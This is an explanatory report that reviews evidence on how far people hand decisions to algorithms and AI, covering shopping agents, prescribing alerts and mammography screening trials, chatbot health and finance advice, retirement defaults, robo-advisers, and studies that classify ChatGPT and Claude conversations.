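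The experiments included no human shoppers, so they can't show whether agents choose better or worse than people, who also favour items near the top of a page. The shop had no detailed product pages, and a customer with no preferences is an extreme case. When the researchers told the agents to prioritise price, price mattered more and the "Overall Pick" label mattered less, but position still had some effect.

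Even a routine model update can change what a shopping agent buys. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent switched from favouring the bottom row of products to favouring the top row, and sales shifted between products. A customer who had told the agent to reorder toothpaste every month could have started receiving another brand without changing the instruction.

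## How often do clinicians and patients follow algorithms?

Hospitals keep better records of people's reliance on algorithms than most shops do. Prescribing software usually logs both its drug warnings and what the doctor does next. A doctor who accepts the software's recommendation without checking it has delegated part of the decision. Many patients also now ask a chatbot before making medical decisions, such as whether to see a doctor.

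### Alerts that doctors mostly dismiss

Prescribing software checks each new prescription against the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as a recorded allergy or two drugs that interact badly. Doctors hand over very little of the decision to this software, because they have already chosen the drug and can override the alert.

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that people reject or change. For alerts about drug interactions, Phansalkar and colleagues found rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%, according to the review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. Many of these alerts deserve to be ignored, so a high override rate doesn't show that doctors rarely let the software influence them. The review describes a large medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts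 per admission. The centre reviewed these alerts, classified 92% as clinically insignificant, and later redesigned the system to show 75% fewer.

About four of those 48 alerts mattered. A 92% override rate could come from a doctor who acted on those four and overrode the other 44, or from one who overrode alerts at random and missed nearly all the important ones. Doctors may drift from the first pattern towards the second because false alarms can make overriding a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns. Some alerts also reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a hospital-admission alert that also appears when an outpatient doctor opens the patient's record.

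The rate also depends on which alerts a hospital counts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often three levels of alert stopped a prescription at one hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1% |

Together, the alerts stopped 33% of the prescriptions. If the hospital switched off the reminders, that share would rise to 56% even if doctors behaved the same way.

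Comparing override rates across patients can help explain why doctors override alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall, 4% in emergency departments and 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% for patients who had taken one of these painkillers before and 4% for the rest. Doctors may have known that the previous users tolerated the drug, or they may have renewed it out of routine.

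Accepting an alert doesn't always mean following it either. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* looked at alerts that recommended blood pressure drugs for people with kidney disease. Primary care doctors overrode more than half, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, check the chart or talk to the patient first. When they accepted the order the software had preselected, they signed it only about a third of the time, so counting clicks on "accept" would have overstated their reliance about threefold.

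### AI as a second opinion

Software that reads medical images answers the same question as the doctor, so it can replace the doctor's judgment more easily than an alert can. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early test of this by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

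| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This looks like strong automation bias, which experience reduced but did not eliminate. But the two columns refer to different scans, so the table doesn't show how many of the 12 scans the same radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. The AI was also imaginary, and it was wrong on 30% of the scans after the first ten.

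Radiologists can also make too little use of AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions, and found that seeing them did not consistently improve diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than its accuracy justified. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. If a harmless shadow looks like disease to both, their agreement makes the radiologist more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, hospitals should usually assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

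*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, does include the unaided comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) in 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that AI errors don't influence experts, and nearly all of Dratsch and colleagues' evidence suggests that they do.

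Clinicians who clearly switch towards the AI's answer may still not have delegated the decision. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their minds about mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. The before-and-after ratings would be the same whether a trainee used the AI to check the scan and saw a lump on a second look or simply deferred to the AI.

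Outside the laboratory, AI support tends to increase the number of cancers radiologists find. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in AI-STREAM, a Korean trial where one radiologist reads each mammogram, detection was 5.70 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The share of women called back for more tests did not change significantly. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. PRAIM did not assign women to AI at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Neither result shows how often radiologists gave up a right or wrong first opinion because of the AI.

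### A score that decides how many doctors look

European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which scans need a second radiologist. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to an AI-supported procedure. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the AI-supported procedure in detail.

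The AI gave each scan in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could mark suspicious spots. Radiologists switched these marks on only after looking at the scan. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans as "extra high risk", and radiologists were told to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

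Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10. Another 0.7% received no score and had standard reading. The remaining 92%, or about 49,000 scans, had one reader instead of the usual two. The score, rather than a radiologist's case-by-case judgment, determined whether a scan had a second reader, though the radiologist could still refer a difficult scan to a meeting of two colleagues.

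Radiologists still decided whether to recall each woman. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans the AI had flagged as extra high risk, dismissing about 400 of its strongest warnings. Within a single trial, people delegated one decision almost completely and overrode the same software most of the time on another, so an average across the two would misrepresent both.

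Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which add interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
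| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than the table suggests. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. That meets the trial's goal of ruling out a rate more than 20% higher, but it doesn't establish that the rate fell. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* still reports fewer missed cancers, based on 82 cases against 93. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might also never have caused harm, although there was no increase in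 the lowest-grade early cancers.

Hernström and colleagues let the radiologists see the risk score while reading, hoping to create "a beneficial bias" that would make them slower to suspect cancer in low-risk scans and quicker in high-risk ones. The same influence misled readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but here it was deliberate and the score is usually informative. Seeing AI output doesn't always help readers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a laboratory study with an unusually high share of cancers, AI support cut reading time from 21 seconds to 13 and reduced false alarms, but readers caught 7% fewer cancers.

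Radiologists' reliance on the AI may have grown during MASAI. The AI-supported group had 20% more cancers detected among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists became used to the AI and trusted it more as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. Chance could also explain the change, because the earlier difference was only borderline significant. All the reading took place at one hospital unit, with one company's AI. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience, so a department of trainees might not get the same results.

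The same kind of AI can reduce or increase workload, depending on how a hospital uses it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study in which AI served as an extra reader after the usual two. The extra reader found more cancers but raised the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. When the researchers modelled AI replacing the second reader for some scans, the workload fell by 44%, but one cancer was missed.

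### Systems that act without a clinician

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, went further by testing AI as a replacement for both radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, which was within the trial's limit for being no worse. Screening programmes have still mostly kept a person in charge.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software outputs an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months. No specialist has to look at the images first. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had no existing diagnosis of this damage. The software doesn't check for other eye diseases, and a specialist still decides on treatment. Some of these patients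 would otherwise have had no eye examination, so for them the software didn't replace a clinician's decision.

In 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, in a pilot run by the company Doctronic. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's medical board wants the pilot halted. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

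A renewal is a smaller decision than a first prescription, since a clinician has already chosen the drug. The chatbot takes over the judgment of whether the drug still suits the patient. That judgment may be a formality for someone who has taken the same pill for ten years, but not if their kidneys have started to fail.

An override rate is useless for judging such systems. If no clinician sees the decision before it takes effect, the rate is zero however good or bad the software is. To evaluate the software, doctors would have to review a random sample of the renewals and refusals without knowing what the chatbot decided.

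### What patients do after asking a chatbot

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. They found that 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons, including 25% who wanted to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% who wanted help deciding whether to go to a doctor. A few months earlier, a poll of 1,343 adults by KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that 32% had asked a chatbot for health advice in the past year and 16% had used one to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that the share of people using AI for health questions in a December 2025 survey was double that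 of the year before.

These figures probably miss some use, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. In KFF's poll, 68% of people had looked up health questions on a search engine, and some of them may have read an AI's answer without thinking of it as AI.

KFF also found that 58% of those who had asked about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. Since 29% of all adults had asked about physical health, roughly 12% of adults asked about it and did not follow up. Among those aged 18 to 29, that share was 21%.

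People who don't follow up with a doctor after using a chatbot haven't necessarily given up a visit. Someone who asks how much protein to eat, for example, was never going to see a doctor about it. A survey by West Health, a non-profit health organisation, and the polling company Gallup comes much closer to measuring the chatbot's effect. It asks whether, in the past 30 days, people did not see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what the AI told them (West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 14% of recent users said yes in late 2025.

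They estimate that this amounts to 14 million adults. The same survey found that 25% of adults, or about 66 million people, had used AI for health information, and 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. The larger estimate seems to rest on a broader definition of a user, because 2,407 people, more than 40% of the sample, answered the question about skipped visits. Both figures are large for a single month.

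Little of this reliance seems to come from strong trust. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information. Even if all of them had skipped a visit, they would make up less than a third of the people who skipped one. The rest acted on advice they trusted only moderately or not at all, perhaps because the problem seemed minor or a visit was expensive.

It is unknown whether they were right to stay at home. Among recent users, 19% said that AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 11% said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Both figures depend on patients' own medical judgment, which they had asked the chatbot to help with. A count of skipped visits also leaves out people who went to a doctor because a chatbot told them to. Far more people use AI alongside a doctor than in place of one. Among recent users, 59% had done research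 with it before a visit and 56% after one.

Without the chatbot, some patients would have had no advice. In KFF's poll, 19% of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 38% of users under 30. Those who could not have seen a provider anyway do not belong in Gallup's 14%. They may rely on the chatbot most, since they have nobody to check its answer with.

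### What gets recorded

| What a researcher needs | Prescribing alert | MASAI | Patient with a chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's advice | Hospital log | Risk score and marks | The chatbot company's records |
| What the person intended before | The original prescription | Not recorded for each scan | Unknown, unless the patient mentions it |
| What the person did | Changed the order or overrode the alert | Recalled the woman or did not | Unknown, unless they see a doctor |
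| How it turned out | The patient's medical record | Medical records and the cancer registry | A medical record, if any, with no link to the chat |

Hospital data have gaps too. A doctor who overrides an alert may choose whichever reason closes it fastest, and if the doctor changes their mind an hour later, that may appear only in another part of the record. But researchers can fill many of these gaps by reading patients' charts. In the MASAI trial, researchers could also count the cancers that the AI and the radiologists had both missed, because Sweden's cancer registry recorded them when they appeared later.

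No one has a complete record of what patients at home ask a chatbot and what they then do. The chatbot company can see which health topics people raise, but the conversation ends before they decide what to do, and a clinic has records only of the patients who came. If someone reads that a headache is probably nothing and goes to bed, neither set of records shows that decision, although it is the kind a chatbot's answer is most likely to have settled.

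Researchers could recover some of this missing information by recruiting people who agree to share their chats and medical records, and asking them before each chat about a symptom whether they plan to see a doctor. This would record what people intended to do before the chatbot advised them. As in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, asking might also change the behaviour, because a person who has just typed "yes, I'll make an appointment" may be less willing to let a chatbot talk them out of it.

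## How much saving, investing and borrowing runs on automatic choices?

Retirement saving is much better documented than chatbot conversations about health, because plan administrators log every contribution and trade. These logs show that people hand over financial decisions on a very large scale, a practice that began well before chatbots and doesn't require AI.

### Saving by default

In a workplace retirement plan with automatic enrolment, the employer takes contributions from a new employee's pay unless the employee opts out. In other plans, employees save only if they sign up. Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026) covers 4.6 million accounts in about 1,300 US plans that the investment company administers. In the plans with automatic enrolment, an estimated 94% of eligible employees took part in 2025, compared with 64% in the plans without it.

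The default explains only part of that 94%. If the two groups of employees are alike, automatic enrolment brought in 30 of every 94 participants, or about a third, and the other 64 would have signed up anyway. But employers choose whether to enrol people automatically, and large employers do so more often, so other differences between the workplaces may account for part of the gap.

Another default determines how the plan invests the money. Most plans name an official default investment, and in 98% of those it is a target-date fund, which shifts its mix of assets as the saver approaches retirement. In a simple hypothetical example, the fund keeps 90% in shares until 25 years before the retirement date, then moves 1.6 percentage points a year into bonds until shares make up 50%. This rule is an algorithm, even though a clerk with a printed table could apply it, and a saver who leaves the money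 in the fund lets the rule determine the mix of assets every year. In doing so, the saver accepts the judgment of the fund's managers, who wrote the rule, and of the employer, who picked the fund.

In 2025, 61% of participants in Vanguard's plans had their whole account in a single target-date fund, up from 2% in 2005. Only 1% of those single-fund investors traded during the year, but people who choose their own investments rarely trade either. Among all participants without a managed account, 5% traded, which implies a rate of roughly 13% for those outside target-date funds. Leaving an account alone is therefore weak evidence that someone never thought about it. Some savers also chose a target-date fund deliberately, and their accounts look the same as those of people who never opened the paperwork.

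About 70% of US private-industry workers have access to a plan of this type. In Vanguard's plans, 83% of eligible employees take part, and 61% of those participants have all their plan savings in one target-date fund. If other plans resemble Vanguard's, roughly 35% of private-industry workers (0.70 × 0.83 × 0.61) have all their plan savings in one such fund.

### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

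A robo-adviser is software that builds an investment portfolio for a particular person and often manages it afterwards. It typically asks about age, income, goals, when the person will need the money and how they would react to a loss. It turns the answers into a score for risk aversion and uses the score to divide the money between investments. A textbook formula for someone choosing between shares and a safe account is

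share of money in shares = expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance)

The extra return is what shares should earn above the safe account, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation of their yearly returns. If the extra return is 5% and the standard deviation is 20%, the variance is 0.04, and a client with a risk aversion of 2.5 gets 0.05 / (2.5 × 0.04), or 50%, in shares. A client with a risk aversion of 5 gets 25%. The client answers the questions, but the software's designers decide whether "I would worry if my savings fell by a fifth" means 2.5 or 5, and that can halve the amount in shares.

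Rebalancing keeps the portfolio near its target. If a client splits $10,000 evenly between shares and the safe account, and shares then rise 20% while the account stays flat, shares make up $6,000 of $11,000, or about 55%. The software sells $500 of shares to restore the even split. A client who has agreed to automatic rebalancing doesn't have to approve the sale.

In an early study of who uses such tools, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) examined a robo-adviser that tailored portfolios to investors' existing holdings and preferences. Adopters and non-adopters had similar demographics and similar earlier dealings with human advisers, but adopters had more money invested and were more active. So this tool did not mainly attract people who wanted to stop thinking about their investments.

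The effects depended on how diversified investors were beforehand. Poorly diversified investors bought more stocks, and their portfolios then fluctuated less and earned better returns. Well-diversified investors ended up with fewer stocks. In an earlier version of the paper, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018) found the clearest gains among people who had held fewer than five stocks.

Investors' trading habits also changed. D'Acunto and colleagues report a decline in three common biases:

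- the disposition effect, which is selling investments that have gained value while keeping those that have lost it;
- trend chasing, which is buying whatever has recently risen;
- the rank effect, which is favouring the best and worst performers in a portfolio when deciding what to sell.

None of the biases disappeared. Investors relied on the tool but paid more attention to their money, logging in to their accounts more often after adopting it. The total assets in such accounts would not measure this attention, because a client who reviews every trade would count the same as one who never logs in.

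Retirement plans give some idea of how many people choose tailored management when another option is the default. In a managed account, an advice service picks and adjusts the investments for each saver. In Vanguard's plans, 7% of participants used one in 2025, while about nine times as many were invested in a single target-date fund. Fewer than half of the plans offered managed accounts, but even in those that did, only 9% of participants used one.

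### Asking a chatbot about money

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, commissioned the research company Yonder to survey 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026 for a review of AI in retail finance. The resulting report, *AI Consumer Research*, found that 16% used AI to help with their personal finances. Of these users, 72% had it explain or summarise information, 61% had it suggest what they should do, and 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

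Asking AI for a suggestion was much more common than following one. The FCA asked people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product what they did next, and allowed more than one answer.

| Product | Compared the advice with other sources | Followed the AI's suggestion | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 62% | 25% | 3% |
| Current accounts | 72% | 22% | 2% |
| Savings accounts | 75% | 22% | 4% |
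| Investments | 78% | 18% | 6% |
| Home insurance | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Vehicle insurance | 75% | 14% | 3% |

Even the middle column overstates delegation, because it includes people who compared the suggestion with other sources before following it. About 69% of consumers had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year, and 17% of those had used AI to help. If a fifth of those AI users followed its suggestion, they make up only about 2% of all consumers. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since someone who used AI for several products had several chances to follow a suggestion.

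These rates are far below the 75.6% of participants who told Luettgau and colleagues that they had followed GPT-4o's advice on personal matters. The questions differed, and Luettgau and colleagues had arranged the conversations for their experiment. People can also check a recommended credit card on a comparison site more easily than they can check advice about a quarrel. People in the FCA's survey may have exaggerated how much they checked.

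The survey doesn't show whether the AI's suggestions were better or worse than a human adviser's. Researchers could check some suggestions fairly easily, such as by comparing the rate on a recommended savings account with the best rate available that day. Whether someone should invest the money instead is harder to judge, because it depends on how much risk they can bear, and two good advisers might disagree.

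Some people who follow the advice also misjudge how well they are protected if it goes wrong. In Britain, a person who loses money on investments after getting advice from a general-purpose chatbot has no formal route to compensation. Only 40% of consumers knew this. Among people who used AI for their finances, 41% believed in at least one protection that doesn't exist, about twice the share among all consumers.

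### How the task changes the answer

People are more willing to hand over some financial tasks than others. The FCA's researchers described to each respondent an imaginary AI service for one of five tasks, chosen at random. They then described two versions with more autonomy and asked about each. The table gives the share who said they would definitely or probably use the service.

| Task | AI only recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within set rules |
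|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between one's own accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |

Each person was randomly assigned a task, so the differences between rows probably come from the tasks. The cause of the differences between columns is less certain because everyone saw the versions in the same order, and some people may have grown warier simply because each description went further than the last.

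*Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a much higher headline figure, from a poll in autumn 2026. It found that 41% of British adults would let an AI assistant cancel unused subscriptions without asking each time, 36% would let it pursue a refund or dispute a charge, and 30% would let it switch them to a better insurance or utilities deal. Only 17% would let it move their savings for a better rate, 12% decide whether to pay upfront or on credit, and 10% buy and sell investments.

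The headline's three-quarters counts everyone who accepted at least one task, and that share grows with the length of the list. The average task appealed to only 24% of people, but if their answers to these six questions were unrelated, 83% would accept at least one. Attest, a consumer-research company, produced the poll for its own annual trends report, which it published with the message that businesses may soon have to win over AI assistants as well as customers. The company therefore had some reason to want a striking result, but its figures for single tasks are close to the FCA's.

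Far more consumers would give an AI ongoing access to their financial data than currently do. In the FCA's survey, 13% would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data. But 16% use AI for their finances, and 14% of those users give it ongoing access, which works out to only about 2% of consumers.

The people most willing to let AI act alone may also be the least likely to catch its mistakes. Among regular AI users who trusted it to admit when it doesn't know something and to avoid misleading them, 51% were likely to use an autonomous financial service, compared with 21% of those who did not.

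### Borrowers and lenders

A person considering a loan can hand several choices to an algorithm, including whether to borrow, which lender to approach and how fast to repay. Only a few people in the FCA's survey had sought debt advice, and nearly half of them used AI for it. The lender decides whether to approve the loan, so figures on automation inside financial firms don't measure how much borrowers hand over.

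The Bank of England and the FCA published their latest survey of firms in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed AI agents. Agents supported decisions at 80% of the firms and carried out actions within predefined rules at 46%. Only 2% of firms, or about two, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

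The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also contains a figure of 2%, but as a share of AI uses rather than of firms. Across 118 firms, 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. A bank with one fully autonomous system among a hundred would count as a firm with autonomous AI, even though only 1% of its uses were autonomous. The matching figures therefore don't show that autonomy stayed the same for two years.

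Neither edition gives the share of loan decisions that are automated. Both cover the whole of finance, including fraud detection and office software, and they count uses, so a tool that sorts emails counts as much as one that screens a million applications. Because both concern AI, they can also miss lenders that automatically reject applicants using a fixed points table, just as a target-date fund can manage savings using a fixed schedule.

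### One household's accounts

The share of financial choices that people hand over depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Suppose a household earns $90,000, the median income of participants in Vanguard's plans. It saves about $6,000 of that, close to the median rate, through the default settings of a workplace plan. The other figures below are invented, and they leave out tax and the mortgage because the household made no choice about either this year.

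| Choice | What settled it | Decisions | Money | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement saving | Plan defaults | 1 | $6,000 | 0 hours |
| Home and car insurance | Automatic renewal | 2 | $4,000 | 0 hours |
| A savings account | The household, after comparing rates | 1 | $5,000 | 3 hours |
| Everyday purchases | The household | 500 | $25,000 | 97 hours |
| Total | | 504 | $40,000 | 100 hours |

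Automatic settings account for 3 of the household's 504 decisions, or 0.6%, but for 25% of the money. The household spent no time on them. If it would have needed 10 hours to handle its pension and insurance itself, the defaults saved 10 of the 110 hours that all its decisions would have taken, or 9%.

Each unit also needs its own counting rule. If the retirement fund adjusts its holdings on 250 days a year and each adjustment counts as a decision, the automatic share of decisions rises from 0.6% to 33% (252 of 753). Money can be counted as this year's contributions or as the existing balance. If the retirement account holds $44,000, about the median in Vanguard's plans, and the household's only other savings are $11,000 in the account it chose itself, a default rule manages 80% of its savings.

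Counting by money keeps hundreds of small purchases from hiding one decision that affects a whole retirement. But the sum involved can differ greatly from the amount that depended on the choice. If the household could have found the same insurance for $3,700, automatic renewal raised its spending by $300, although the table includes the full $4,000. The retirement default may have added the full $6,000 to the household's savings if it would otherwise have saved nothing, or added nothing if it would have signed up anyway.

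## What do records of AI conversations show about who decides?

A pension provider's records show that someone's money went into a default fund, but not whether the person thought about it first. Chatbot companies hold fuller records, because a conversation can contain the question, the advice and the person's reply. To protect privacy, researchers who study these conversations mostly have an AI model label each one, instead of reading them themselves, and then count the labels.

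### Labelling chats that nobody reads

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. The researchers sampled one message from each conversation. Software removed personal details, and a language model then followed written instructions to sort each message into categories. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" makes no sense without context. The researchers saw only the categories. *OpenAI Signals* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, for the figures it now publishes regularly, OpenAI also leaves out small groups and adds random noise so that nobody can trace the statistics back to a person.

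Anthropic has a similar tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person wants, and Anthropic's model Claude answers it for every conversation in the study. The tool then groups the answers and shows the researcher a description of each group and its share of the total.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams study its data using their own questions. Anthropic (2026) reports that the results were sensitive to wording, and that a poorly phrased question could put conversations in categories that misrepresent them. Such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by rewriting their questions over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't do this because each new set of results needed a privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat,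 a public collection of chats, where they could compare the labels with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

One of the three teams, from Stanford University, describes its checks in detail in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question. At first the model's labels matched the team's 56% of the time, and the team reworded the instructions until the labels matched for every conversation in the sample. With only ten conversations, a model that is right 80% of the time would get a perfect score about once in nine attempts, and rewording the instructions to fit the same ten makes a perfect score even more likely. The percentages below are therefore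 less exact than samples of hundreds of thousands of conversations would suggest.

### Asking and doing

Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting work such as an email or code, and "expressing" means neither.

| ChatGPT messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period, May 2024 to June 2025 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
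| Late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |
| Work-related messages | 35% | 56% | 9% |

The paper's categories of "doing" and "asking" don't correspond to delegating a decision and keeping it. One of its examples of doing is a request to make an email more formal. The user has already decided whom to write to and what to tell them, and hands over only the wording. An example of asking is what to look for when choosing a health plan. ChatGPT gives only advice, but the advice could determine which plan the person buys. Asking also includes factual questions, such as who was president after Lincoln, that may not affect any choice.

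People sent more messages handing over work ("doing" messages), even though these fell as a share of all messages. In July 2024, asking and doing messages each made up roughly 46% of the total. The doing share then fell by about 11 percentage points, but total messages grew from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, so doing messages rose from roughly 200 million to 900 million a day.

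OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, and that "asking" remains the largest category outside work. This is a comparison of two settings, although the title suggests a change over time. OpenAI continues to publish the monthly shares in *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026. The series leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so it probably misses much of the work that people hand over most completely.

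### From directive chats to a scale of autonomy

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations by how the user and Claude work together. In a "directive" conversation, the user sets a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user also hands over the task but reports results back as needed. Anthropic counts both as automation. It counts three other patterns as augmentation: learning about a topic, working with Claude on a task over several rounds, and asking Claude to check one's own work.

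Anthropic (2026), in the Index report *Economic primitives*, follows these shares on Claude.ai, its consumer website, through 2025:

| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive conversations | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

By November, more than half of the rise seen in August in handing over whole tasks had disappeared, so people may not have been learning to delegate as quickly as it had seemed. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory of earlier chats, may have encouraged people to work with Claude over several rounds. It also used a newer Claude model to label the November conversations, and its earlier tests had shown that different models can label the same material differently, though usually not by much. Anthropic's later Index report (2026) found another slight rise in augmentation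 in February 2026.

Automation is also a poor measure of how many decisions people hand over. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French. The conversation is directive, but the original text leaves Claude little to decide. *Economic primitives* therefore added a separate measure of autonomy, which rates how much decision-making the user gives Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

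Between November 2025 and February 2026, augmentation rose slightly, which suggests more collaboration, but users also gave Claude more autonomy. A change in what people used Claude for may explain part of this. Over the same months, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The averages could therefore have changed even if people handled each kind of task the same way as before.

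People don't seem to delegate more to Claude as they gain experience. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to give Claude a task and leave it to finish, and more likely to work on it with Claude over several rounds. But this comparison doesn't follow the same people over time, and those who found Claude disappointing may have left before six months.

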